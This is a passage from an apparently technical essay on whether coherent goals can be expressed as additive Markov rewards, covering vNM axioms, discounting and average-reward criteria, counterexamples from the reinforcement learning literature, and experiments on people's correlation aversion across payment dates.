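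Pitis compares horizon continuity to countable transitivity, an axiom that Sobel introduced in 1975. As its name suggests, countable transitivity extends transitivity to infinite chains of preferences, whereas Pitis states his axiom in terms of utilities. Sobel proved a similar result about optimal policies. (Bowling and colleagues mention both axioms as alternatives to their own rule, but attribute each to the other author.)

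Pitis also proves that, in problems with finitely many states and under a technical condition, the effect on present utility of what happens after n steps must vanish as n grows. If every discount factor is one, as additivity requires, only the transition probabilities can make this effect vanish, so the agent must reach an end with probability one. Pitis confirms that episodic tasks with a discount factor of one satisfy all seven of his axioms.

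### Tasks that are certain to end

In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent receives a negative reward at each step until it reaches a goal, and no reward after that. A policy is suitable if it reaches the goal with probability one. Suppose a robot loses 1 each time it pushes a door, and each push has a one-half chance of opening it. The robot needs two pushes on average, so pushing until the door opens is worth −2. If it also loses 1 for each step it spends doing nothing, the total for never pushing falls without limit, so undiscounted totals correctly rank pushing higher.

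*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) likewise accepts undiscounted totals when the agent can be certain of reaching its goal, and adds that discounting later rewards is hard to justify in many realistic problems. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) instead considers only policies whose sum of rewards converges with probability one, possibly to infinity, and has a well-defined expected value. This excludes the policy with swinging sums.

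Even a policy that is certain to end can have an infinite expected total reward. Suppose an agent gets a coffee worth 1 at each step, and stops after 2 steps with probability ½, after 4 with probability ¼, after 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. There are infinitely many possible stopping times, and each contributes 1 to the expected total. Bowling and colleagues avoid such cases by allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

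Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that Savage's sure-thing principle could extend the theory to endless histories. The principle requires that if every outcome of a lottery L is at least as good as M, then L is at least as good as M. But this conflicts with additivity if the lottery just described is allowed. Suppose that lottery had a utility U, to which its first K possibilities contribute K. By the sure-thing principle, the rest are together at least as good as the shortest history among them, so they contribute a positive amount. U must therefore exceed K for every K, which is impossible for a real number.

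### Averages and discount factors close to one

Ranking policies by their average reward alone satisfies the vNM axioms wherever the averages exist, since the average of a mixture is the same mixture of the averages. But under this ranking, a finite gain in total reward has no value.

Jonsson illustrates the problem with a single choice between two reward streams:

(2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …).

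Both streams have an average of 1, even if c is a million. Under eventual comparison, the first stream's lead alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, neither stream stays ahead, and no policy is optimal, meaning at least as good as every other.

The average overtaking criterion, which Arthur Veinott introduced in 1966, compares streams by the running average of the lead. Here that average approaches 1 − c, so the first stream is better if c is below 1 and the second is better if c is above 1. For the policy with sums 1, −1, 1, −1, …, the running average approaches zero, so the policy ties with doing nothing.

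Jonsson derives this criterion from three axioms, for problems with finitely many states and actions and for policies that use the same rule at every step:

- Raising one or more rewards and lowering none makes a stream better.
- Adding the same stream to both options doesn't change their ranking.
- If a stream has average m, getting m now and the stream one step later is as good as getting the stream immediately.

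The third axiom, the compensation principle, directly gives the break-even value in the example. The second stream is c followed by the first stream, whose average is 1, so the two are equally good when c = 1. More generally, delaying an endless continuation with average m by living through t first changes its value by r(t) − m, whereas additivity would require a change of r(t). The two changes are equal when m is zero, as it is for tasks that end.

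Restricting the policies matters because, according to a proof Jonsson cites, nobody can explicitly define a complete ranking of all streams of zeros and ones that satisfies the first axiom and ranks two streams equally whenever swapping two entries turns one into the other.

Another approach keeps discounting but lets the discount factor tend to one. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to one. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the classical theorem that finite problems always have such a policy, and extends the idea to agents that care about risk.

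Comparing policies at discount factors close to one still violates continuity. A chance p of one unit per step is worth p/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5 when γ is above 1 − p/5, so any positive p is enough if γ is close enough to one. The policy with swinging sums is worth (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is small but positive, so it now beats doing nothing.

| Criterion | Sums 1, −1, 1, −1, … against nothing | Single gain of 5 against nothing | Continuity |
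|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual comparison | Unranked | Gain is better | Fails |
| Average reward | Tie | Tie | Holds |
| Average overtaking | Tie | Gain is better | Fails |
| All discount factors close to one | Swinging sums are better | Gain is better | Fails |

*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) treats Blackwell optimality as a series of tie-breaks. It ranks policies first by average reward, then by bias, then by the bias they would have if the negative of the previous bias replaced the reward, and so on. The Blackwell optimal policies are those that are optimal at every stage.

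*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) outlines a learning method for the first two stages, in problems where the long-run average can depend on where the agent starts. The method first searches for the best average. It then solves a second average-reward problem, in which the reward is the negative of the estimated bias and the agent may use only actions that approximately preserve the first solution. According to the paper, the result should be close to bias-optimal when the approximations are accurate enough.

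*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to language models that should answer correctly as often as possible and, subject to that, keep their answers short. Blackwell optimality ranks the aims in this order because, with a discount factor close enough to one, a shorter answer can't make up for a lower chance of success. This ranking has the same structure as ranking policies by average reward and then by bias, and it violates continuity in the same way.

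### When an optimal policy exists

A complete ranking of policies can still have no best policy. Suppose an agent can eat a cake only once, and eating it on day n is worth 1 − 1/n. Every policy has an expected total of at least 0 and less than 1, and ranking policies by these totals satisfies all four vNM axioms. But whatever the agent plans, eating the cake on some later day would be better.

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup study tasks with a fixed last step and finitely many actions and observations. They call a policy optimal if, after every history that can occur, continuing with it is at least as good as continuing with any other policy. A complete and transitive ranking of lotteries doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

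In the paper's counterexample, an agent decides whether to press a button, sees the result of a fair coin toss, and decides again. It likes pressing the button if its lottery is certain to begin with "didn't press, saw heads", and dislikes pressing it otherwise. Before the toss, no policy can make heads certain, so the best plan is never to press. Once the agent has held back and seen heads, pressing is better, so no policy is best at both points.

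These preferences violate independence, and Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that half of that axiom is enough to rule out such cases. If preferences are complete and transitive, and A ≽ B always implies pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, then some optimal policy doesn't randomise. The proof works backwards from the last decision, choosing a best action after each history. The condition ensures that improving each possible continuation can't make the whole lottery worse.

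Neither continuity nor the other half of independence is necessary for optimal policies to exist. An agent might maximise one expected utility and use a second only to break ties. Another might refuse any avoidable risk of disaster and, when some risk is unavoidable, care only about minimising it. The cautious agent can prefer one safe option to another but be indifferent between them once we mix both with the same chance of disaster. Both agents have optimal policies, but no reward function describes their preferences, even if rewards can depend on the whole history.

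The proof works backwards from the last decision. The agent with the growing cake satisfies every condition on preferences but has no last decision. If it had to eat by day 20, its optimal policy would be to wait until then and eat a cake worth 0.95.

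## Counterexamples: coherent goals that violate additivity

Many sensible goals violate additivity, but the published counterexamples do so in different ways. Some goals satisfy all four vNM axioms but have a utility function that isn't a sum. Others also violate independence or continuity, so no real-valued expected utility function represents them. Still others can't be expressed as preferences over histories. The usual repair, recording more of the past in the state, works for the goals that have a utility function but largely fails for the rest.

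### A goal worth achieving once

Let c now be a vaccination that protects for life. The agent values no dose at 0 and one dose at 1, and a second dose adds nothing, so u(c) = u(cc) = 1. The agent maximises the expected value of u, so its preferences satisfy the vNM axioms. But an additive agent must be indifferent between one dose for certain and a fair coin toss between two doses and none. This agent prefers the certain dose, because it values that at 1 and the toss at ½.

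The agent isn't memoryless either. It prefers a dose to nothing at first, but not after it has had one.

To check whether a discount factor could account for this, we can apply the test from the proof, which gives γ(c) = u(cc)/u(c) − 1 = 0. This is correct if the agent cares only about the vaccination, because then u(c·h) = 1 + 0 × u(h) = 1 whatever follows, as if the vaccination ended the episode. But suppose the agent also likes cake (b), which is worth 1 both before and after the vaccination. Then u(cb) = 2, which requires γ(c) = 1, while the second dose still adds nothing, which requires γ(c) = 0. A Markov reward with a fixed multiplier can therefore easily express a once-only goal when it is the agent's only goal, but not when it is one of several.

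### Actions whose value depends on other actions

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from policies instead of histories. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, each of which assigns one action to each state. A reward function expresses this task if all the acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. The paper gives two examples of tasks that no Markov reward function can express, each in an environment with two states and two actions.

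In one example, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. But an agent that takes action 2 in the left state never reaches the right one, so a policy that differs only in the right state produces the same history and collects the same rewards. Bowling and colleagues point out that this example violates their assumption that preferences between policies follow from preferences between the histories they produce. Additivity is not involved. Someone might still care what an agent would do in a state it never reaches, but no preference over histories can represent that concern.

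The other example is more of a problem for additivity. The acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. For example, a staircase light has a switch at each end. The light is off, a robot will pass both switches, and its owner wants the light on afterwards. The robot should flip exactly one switch, and it doesn't matter which.

Let the owner's utility be 1 if the light ends up on and 0 otherwise. Suppose we could write this as a sum, with rewards F₁ and L₁ for flipping or leaving the first switch, and F₂ and L₂ for the second. The two good histories have a combined utility of

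(F₁ + L₂) + (L₁ + F₂) = 2.

The two bad histories have a combined utility of

(F₁ + F₂) + (L₁ + L₂) = 0.

Both lines are sums of the same four rewards, so this is impossible. It would still be impossible if the two good histories differed in value, since they could never both be worth more than both bad ones.

Multipliers don't help, because the goal violates memorylessness. The robot should leave the second switch if it flipped the first, and flip the second if it left the first. Bowling and colleagues correctly conclude that the example violates temporal γ-indifference, but their printed argument considers only one of the two first actions. Preferring to leave the second switch after flipping the first is compatible with a positive multiplier. The contradiction appears only when we also consider the other first action.

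Abel and colleagues mention a less artificial task of this kind, "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. Going up everywhere and going right everywhere are both acceptable, but a reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to go up in some squares and right in others.

Some of the failures come from requiring acceptable policies to tie exactly. Suppose the only unacceptable policy takes action 2 in both states. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives the acceptable policies totals of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. This reward seems good enough for most purposes, but it doesn't give the acceptable policies equal totals. Any Markov reward that does also gives the unacceptable policy the same total.

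To see how common inexpressible tasks are, the paper sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each configuration of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions, and used a linear program to check whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every configuration, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. I wouldn't rely much on the exact proportions, because people don't choose their goals at random.

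### Penalties on variance and constraints on averages

Bowling and colleagues also consider an agent that dislikes variance. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. It maximises its expected total minus λ times the variance of the total. If it always takes the 1, its total is 1 or 2 with equal probability, which is worth 1.5 − λ/4. If it instead takes 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, its total is always 1. When λ is greater than 2, the agent prefers the second plan, so after receiving 1 it turns down another 1.

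A Markov reward can't produce this plan if the state doesn't record the first payment. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference, but independence fails too. With λ above 2, the agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, yet it values a fair toss between them at ½ − λ/4, which is less than zero, so it would rather have nothing than a half chance of 1. With a smaller penalty, the agent still rejects a half chance of x whenever x is greater than 2/λ. Because the agent also violates independence, it is a weak counterexample to additivity in particular. Exponential utility represents caution without violating independence.

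Constraints on averages cause a similar problem. Suppose a taxi must maximise its expected earnings while keeping its expected safety score at or above zero, and any option that meets the constraint is better than any that doesn't.

| Option | Earnings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A: drive normally | 1 | 0 |
| B: speed | 3 | −1 |
| C: drive very carefully | 0 | 1 |
| D: stay parked | 0 | 0 |

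The taxi prefers A to B because B violates the constraint. An equal mixture of A and C has expected earnings of 0.5 and a safety score of 0.5. An equal mixture of B and C has expected earnings of 1.5 and a safety score of exactly zero, which the constraint allows, so the taxi prefers it to the mixture with A, and this reversal violates independence.

Continuity fails as well. The taxi prefers A to D and D to B, so some mixture of A and B should be exactly as good as D. But any chance of B pushes the expected safety score below zero and makes the mixture worse than D, while A for certain is better than D. (Bowling and colleagues draw the same conclusions from an example of their own, although they treat one history as allowed in the argument about independence and as forbidden in the argument about continuity.)

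They add that such goals violate a weaker condition, which they call sequential consistency and consider much harder to reject than independence. It requires that if one continuation of a history is better than another while that history is only possible, it stays better once the history is certain. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi must drive very carefully or may choose between A and B. Before the toss, the best plan is to speed if it gets the choice, because its careful driving if the coin lands the other way makes up for the speeding. Once the toss has given it the choice, speeding is forbidden. Whether the taxi may endanger its passengers thus depends on how carefully it would have driven if the coin had landed the other way.

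### Several objectives at once

We could instead give safety a fixed price and let the taxi maximise earnings plus k times its safety score. This restores the vNM axioms, and it also preserves additivity. If u₁ and u₂ are both sums of rewards, then

w₁u₁(t·h) + w₂u₂(t·h) = [w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t)] + [w₁u₁(h) + w₂u₂(h)],

so the weighted sum has the reward w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t), and its discount factor is still one. Having several objectives is therefore no obstacle to additivity if the agent trades them off at fixed rates.

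Other ways of combining objectives do violate the axioms. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as a rule for combining several rewards, then so does some linear weighting of those rewards. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955. If a group and all its members satisfy the vNM axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

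The paper lists several rules that no reward can express, except in degenerate cases. One is a constraint like the taxi's. The table gives three others, with small examples showing which axiom each violates. The pairs in the table are expected totals for two objectives.

| Rule | Example | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the first objective and use the second only to break ties | Any chance of (1, 0), and otherwise (0, 0), beats (0, 1) | Continuity |
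| Maximise whichever objective is doing worse | (2, 0) and (0, 2) tie, but an equal mixture gives (1, 1), which is better than both | Independence |
| Count how many objectives reach a target of 1 | (2, 0) beats (0, 0), but they tie after an equal mixture with (−2, 0) | Independence |

Even fixed weights cause trouble when the objectives have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. Work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

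| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent repeats the same calculation each day, it will always decide to play for just one more day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

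The violation appears within two days. The agent prefers a day of play to a day of work, because 0.5 is greater than 0.3. But after a day of play, another day of play adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a day of work adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent prefers work. The combined preferences aren't memoryless, although each objective on its own is.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. For histories, the argument can be reconstructed as follows. Suppose the combined utility w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ had a single discount factor γ(t). Take two lotteries that are equally good for the first objective but not for the second. Putting t in front of both multiplies the difference in their combined utility by γ₂(t), because only the second objective contributes to it, so γ(t) = γ₂(t). Swapping the objectives gives γ(t) = γ₁(t), so the two objectives must have the same discount factor. Additive objectives always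 do, because their discount factor is 1.

Pitis proposes making the weights depend on the past by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. Play and work both start with a weight of 1. After one day the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so the agent works, as it planned to. This adds only one number per objective to the state. However, the weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 1.8 each day, and after ten days it is about 357 times its starting value. Pitis objects that the first day's preferences then determine all later ones, and suggests letting the inherited weights gradually fade, though this makes the agent somewhat less consistent.

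### Risk and money

Skalse and Abate also asked whether a new reward function could make an agent cautious about its original rewards. Suppose it should prefer a certain total of 5 to a half chance of 11. In expected utility theory, we would apply a concave function to the total, one that flattens out as the total grows. The paper proves that no Markov reward can have this effect if the discount factor is fixed at 0.5 or more. If two discounted sums rank all endless histories in the same way, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. (Exponential utility avoids this result by giving each transition its own multiplier.)

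Undiscounted sums over finite histories obey a similar rule, for a simpler reason. Suppose coffee and cake have positive rewards r(a) and r(b). An additive agent likes n coffees at least as much as m slices of cake exactly when n × r(a) ≥ m × r(b). By varying n and m, we can find the ratio r(a)/r(b) to any precision without using lotteries. So an additive agent's choices between histories that involve no risk determine its attitude to risk. If one coffee is exactly as good as two slices of cake, the agent must be indifferent between one slice for certain and a 50% chance of a coffee.

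Adding utilities across stages has awkward consequences for money. Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, considers someone who can take $400 or a 50 per cent chance of $1,000. Suppose the utilities of $0, $400 and $1,000 are 0, 0.6 and 1, so the person takes the $400. If the person faces this choice 100 times and we add the utilities, always taking the $400 gives a total utility of 60, while always gambling gives an expected total of 50. Yet the gambler expects $50,000 instead of $40,000, and has less than a 2 per cent chance of ending up with less than $40,000.

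Someone with exponential utility for money who refuses a gamble once will refuse it in any number of independent repetitions, because earlier winnings never affect their attitude to the next bet. Megiddo therefore goes too far in arguing from the law of large numbers that anyone must prefer to gamble if the bet comes up often enough. The economist Paul Samuelson had criticised the same inference in 1963.

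The claim that stage utilities can't simply be added has better support from another part of the paper. If only total wealth matters, then after receiving r₁ a person values a further payment r₂ at

u(r₁ + r₂) − u(r₁),

which Megiddo calls its conditional utility. With u(x) = ln(1 + x), someone who has won nothing so far takes the $400, but someone who has already won $1,000 gambles. These preferences aren't memoryless. If u is a straight line, the conditional utility is u(r₂) whatever came before.

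The converse also holds. If only the total matters, receiving x dollars and then y dollars is exactly as good as receiving x + y dollars at once. Additivity then gives

r(x + y) = r(x) + r(y).

So n payments of x are worth n times as much as one, and the reward for any fraction of a dollar is that fraction of the reward for a dollar. If more money is always better, r(x) must equal kx for some positive k. An additive agent that cares only about its total wealth must therefore be risk-neutral about money.

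An additive agent can be cautious about money only if it cares how the money is divided into payments. The person above, with rewards of 0.6 for $400 and 1 for $1,000, would rather receive two payments of $400, for a total reward of 1.2, than one of $1,000. That is absurd for someone saving for a house, but it could make sense for someone who must spend each payment the day it arrives. Models of repeated games, which Megiddo criticises for adding up stage utilities, are easier to defend if the utilities represent enjoyment at each stage rather than accumulated money.

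### What could have happened

"You should always be able to return to where you started" is a reasonable instruction for a robot, and the robot can follow it without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call tasks like this modal, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. Suppose a robot walks through a door and spends the day in an office. In one building the door stays unlocked, and in another it locks behind the robot. If the robot never tries the door, its history may be the same in both buildings, but it has followed the instruction in only one.

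The paper proves that for every modal task and every environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly. But if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward does so in all environments. A designer who knew the building could penalise every room with no way back, but would have to identify those rooms first, and the list would be wrong in the next building.

The task violates the earlier assumption that a goal is a preference over histories, stated without reference to the environment. It does not violate any of the axioms about lotteries. If the robot can observe the lock, the history records the difference, so an ordinary reward can penalise it. Otherwise the designer has to supply the information.

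### The order of good and bad times

Additivity also makes the order of events irrelevant, including the order of good and bad years in a life. The philosopher David Velleman rejected this in "Well-Being and Time" (1991). He compared a life that begins in hardship and ends in success with one that begins well and gets worse. He argued that most of us would think the improving life better, even if the good and bad moments add up to the same total in both lives.

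Giving later years more weight wouldn't satisfy Velleman, because he thought the relations between events matter. A failure that teaches someone how to succeed becomes part of a worthwhile story, while the same failure followed by unrelated luck is merely a misfortune. If, for example, a business failure is worth −2 and a later success is worth 5, they add up to 3 however they are related. Velleman could value the pair at 5 if the success grew out of the failure.

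Defenders of summation reply that the two lives don't contain the same goods. Fred Feldman, who defends a form of hedonism in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), argues that we naturally imagine the person whose life is improving as taking pleasure in the improvement. If so, that pleasure is a further event worth, say, 2, which brings the total to 5. The remaining disagreement is about cases in which we hold every such feeling fixed. Anyone who thinks the improving life is still better in those cases must reject additivity for histories of experiences.

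### Other ways to specify a goal

If a Markov reward can't express a goal, another kind of specification might. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of them. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The comparison covers only policies that use the same rule at every step. Five of the 17 can each express a task that the other four can't:

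- Reward machines add a small device with finitely many internal states, which tracks progress and determines the current reward.
- Linear temporal logic ranks policies by the probability that a formula is true, such as "eventually reach the office and never enter the laboratory".
- Limit-average reward ranks policies by their long-run reward per step.
- Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, for example to encourage random behaviour.
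- Outer nonlinear Markov rewards apply a function to the *expected* total, for example to keep it close to a target.

The last of these can violate independence. If the target is 1, guaranteed totals of 0 and 2 are equally bad, but a fair coin toss between them is perfect.

Subramani and colleagues prove that if we instead apply the function to each history's total, before taking the expectation, the method is as expressive as assigning an arbitrary number to every endless history. This is possible because a discounted total can encode the whole history. Suppose coffee has a reward of 1, cake has a reward of 2, and the discount factor is one tenth. A history that begins with coffee and then cake has a total starting with 1.2, while cake and then coffee gives 2.1. The digits record every reward in order, so a suitable function can turn them into any utility we like. Without discounting, the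 first two rewards add up to 3 in either order, so the total doesn't record which came first.

According to the paper, the most expressive specifications in its ranking are probably too hard to optimise in general, and it recommends choosing a specification to suit the task.

### Putting the past into the state

Defenders of Markov rewards usually reply that the state leaves out relevant information. In the vaccination example, we can add one bit to the state that records whether the agent has had a dose. The first dose changes the bit from "no" to "yes" and has reward 1, while any later dose leaves it at "yes" and has reward 0. Two doses are then worth 1 + 0 = 1, as they should be, and cake can keep its reward of 1 whether the bit is "no" or "yes".

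The preferences are the same under the enlarged description, but they now satisfy additivity because a first dose and a second dose are different transitions. The version of the axiom with states lets us exchange prefixes only if they end in the same state, so we can no longer compare the value of a dose after an earlier dose with its value without one.

The same method works for many of the other cases. The robot on the stairs has to remember whether it flipped the first switch. Someone who cares about total wealth has to know that total, and the reward for a payment is then Megiddo's conditional utility. Discounted reward can also be written as a plain sum. Bowling and colleagues allow a designer to supply rewards that are already discounted, which requires tracking the product of the discount factors so far. After two steps with a factor of 0.9, this product is 0.81, so a slice of cake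 worth 6 has a reward of 4.86.

How much does the state have to record? For goals with a utility function, there is an exact answer. Two pasts h and g can share a state if and only if every continuation f adds the same amount after both:

u(h·f) − u(h) = u(g·f) − u(g).

If some continuation added different amounts after the two pasts, no reward based on their shared state could be right for both. If every continuation adds the same amount after both, we can use those amounts as the rewards, and continuations will still add equal amounts after both pasts are extended by the same step. An additive agent needs only one state. The agent that wants one vaccination needs two, and the agent with logarithmic utility for money needs one for every level of wealth.

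Enlarging the state helps less with the agent that penalises variance. Bowling and colleagues say that it overcomes the problem, and it does give the right plan, because once the state records the first payment, we can reward the agent for choosing the opposite. But it can't reproduce the agent's ranking of all lotteries. That ranking violates independence, and any ranking by expected total reward satisfies independence, however detailed the state. The same is true of the taxi with a constraint on its average safety.

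At the other extreme, we can put the whole history into the state and use the history-dependent reward from the first section,

r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

With u(ε) = 0, the rewards along a history t₁t₂…tₙ add up to

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + … + [u(t₁…tₙ) − u(t₁…tₙ₋₁)] = u(t₁…tₙ).

The intermediate terms cancel, so even the utilities of the agent that wants one vaccination and the owner of the staircase light can be written as sums. Skalse and Abate mention a related exception to their theorem about risk. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a reward can produce any transformation of the original total.

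If every history starts from the beginning and the state records all of it, two different prefixes never end in the same state. Additivity then has no prefixes to exchange, so it rules nothing out. Saying that an agent maximises an undiscounted sum of rewards on such states means only that it satisfies the vNM axioms. The claim implies more only if we limit what the state may record.

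## Experiments on people's preferences over sequences

Suppose someone will receive €5 or €10 today and €5 or €10 again in four weeks, depending on a fair coin. There are two ways to arrange this:

- Matched: €10 both times on heads, €5 both times on tails.
- Mixed: €10 today and €5 later on heads, €5 today and €10 later on tails.

Either way, the agent has a half chance of receiving €10 at each date, so an additive agent is indifferent, with or without discounting. If people who satisfy the vNM axioms prefer the mixed payments, they are correlation averse, and no sum with a fixed weight for each date can describe their preferences.

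### Matched and mixed payments

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, ran this test in 2009 with 413 Danes sampled to represent the adult population. Each person made 40 choices between a matched and a mixed option. The high prize ranged from 2,000 to 4,500 kroner and the low prize from 50 to 250, and the two payments were two weeks to a year apart. Each person had a one-in-ten chance of receiving the money from one of these choices.

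The probability of heads, p, rose from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. By choosing the matched option, an additive agent gains

D(2p − 1)[v(high) − v(low)],

where v is the value of a payment and D is the weight on the later date. The earlier payment cancels, because it is high with probability p in both options. The agent therefore switches from mixed to matched at exactly p = ½, however much it discounts and however cautious it is about single payments.

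To estimate how far people depart from this, Andersen and colleagues also collected choices between lotteries paid on the same day and between certain payments on different dates. They fitted one model to all three sets of choices, in which people maximise the expected value of

[D₁v(x₁) + D₂v(x₂)]^(1−η) / (1−η).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two payments. Utility is additive if η is zero, and a positive η means correlation aversion. The estimate of η was 0.32 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.40), and the estimated discount rate was 11.4 per cent a year. Assuming other forms of discounting, including one with extra weight on the present, barely changed the estimate of η.

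With prizes of 3,850 and 100 kroner, an agent that followed the estimates without error would switch at about p = 0.58, while an additive agent would switch at 0.5. Their choices would therefore differ in only one row out of ten, the row with p = 0.5, where the additive agent is indifferent. The effect on value is larger. At p = 0.5, the matched option is worth 1,522 kroner per date less than its expected payment under the model, and 612 of those kroner come from correlation aversion.

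### Separating additivity from independence

Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured how much 256 students in Rotterdam valued gambles over €5 and €10, without using a formula for utility. The students chose between each gamble and various certain amounts paid that day, and each student received the outcome of one randomly selected choice.

Besides the matched and mixed payments, the students valued a gamble with a separate coin toss for each date. All four sequences of payments then have probability ¼, so

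separate = ½ matched + ½ mixed.

This lets us test the two axioms separately. If the vNM axioms hold, the utility of the separate tosses is exactly halfway between the utilities of the other two gambles. If utility is also additive, all three gambles are equally good. The table shows the average differences in value, as percentages of the value of the separate tosses.

| Dates of payment | Mixed over separate | Separate over matched | Mixed over matched |
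|---|---|---|---|
| Today and 4 weeks | 6.3 | −0.7 | 5.6 |
| 1 and 5 weeks | 9.1 | −2.1 | 6.9 |
| 1 and 24 weeks | 7.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 |

The students were correlation averse on average, but Rohde and Yu classified 34 to 38 per cent as neutral and 12 to 17 per cent as correlation seeking. They also compared each student's attitudes in the first two columns, which should agree under expected utility. For any given pair of dates, the attitudes differed for 58 to 68 per cent of students, and Rohde and Yu conclude that most students violated expected utility.

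I think noise could account for a good part of that. The certain amounts rose in steps of €1, and the average valuations lay between €10 and €15, so the whole effect in the last column is about one step. A mildly averse student could give the same answer for every gamble and look neutral. Errors in valuing the separate tosses also affect the first two columns in opposite directions, because a student who overstates that value by €1 seems to dislike both matched and mixed payments. Rohde and Yu found a negative correlation between the two measures, and 48 of the 251 students they kept in the sample were averse in one comparison and seeking in the other. Real violations of independence could also produce this pattern.

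Such violations can make someone who adds up values across dates look correlation averse. Suppose someone adds up the two payments but treats a half chance of the better total as if it were a 40 per cent chance. The matched payments are then worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14, while the mixed payments always total 15. This person prefers the mixed payments only because they underweight the chance of the better total.

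Andersen and colleagues allowed for this by estimating a probability weighting function along with η. In their data, the weighting had the opposite effect. The fitted function turns a probability of 0.5 into about 0.56, which on its own would favour the matched option, so the estimate of η rose to 0.47. Their finding therefore doesn't depend on the independence axiom, although it still depends on the formula for utility.

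### Testing without a formula

Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2018), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, did not use the formula and designed their test to allow for noise. They gave 103 students in Singapore 41 budgets of 100 tokens each. Students spent the tokens on four possible payments, each tied to either heads or tails and due in either one week or nine weeks. The prices of the payments changed between budgets. Students received 22 Singapore dollars on average, including a fixed 12.

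For each student, Lanier and colleagues computed how much of the budget the student must have wasted if their preferences had a given property. They found that 90 per cent of students fitted some utility function while wasting no more than 5 per cent. Random choices almost never passed this test. Nearly 80 per cent still passed if the utility function also had to treat heads and tails alike and favour earlier payment. When it had to be neutral about correlation, only 22.3 per cent passed. Replacing neutrality with correlation aversion brought the figure back above 75 per cent. (Aversion is the easier condition to meet, since a neutral student satisfies it in the weak sense, so the low figure for neutrality is the more informative one.)

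The effect of prices supports the same conclusion. When the later payment on heads became more expensive, students bought much more of the earlier payment on heads. When the earlier payment on tails became more expensive, the effect on the earlier payment on heads was only about a seventh as large. If each of the four payments contributed value separately, the two effects should be similar. The students apparently treated the two payments on the same side of the coin as substitutes.

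Correlation aversion also complicates an earlier result that seemed to violate independence. In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) let people divide money between a sooner and a later payment. If both payments become equally risky, discounted expected utility predicts the same division as before, because every term shrinks by the same factor. People's choices changed sharply, and Andreoni and Sprenger inferred a direct preference for certainty.

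But they drew lots separately for the two dates, so dividing the money between them reduced the chance of getting nothing. That matters to a correlation-averse person but not to an additive agent. *Identifying Time Preferences With Experiments* makes this objection and argues that correlation aversion predicts the observed pattern without a special taste for certainty. Stephen Cheung tested the idea in a 2015 comment. When one lottery decided both payments, the effect fell by about half, so diversification across dates seems to explain only part of it.

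### Time or total money?

All of these experiments used money, and people can save money. In the example at the start, the matched payments total €20 or €10, while the mixed payments always total €15. Someone who dislikes risk and puts everything into one bank account will choose the mixed payments even if they don't care about the dates. That choice still violates additivity if each payment is a transition, since an additive agent that cares only about its total must be risk neutral. But it tells us little about whether people add up experiences.

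Rohde and Yu reply that pooling is less plausible when the payments are 23 weeks apart, and their results for that delay were similar. This is weak evidence against pooling, since people could still keep €10 in a bank account for 23 weeks.

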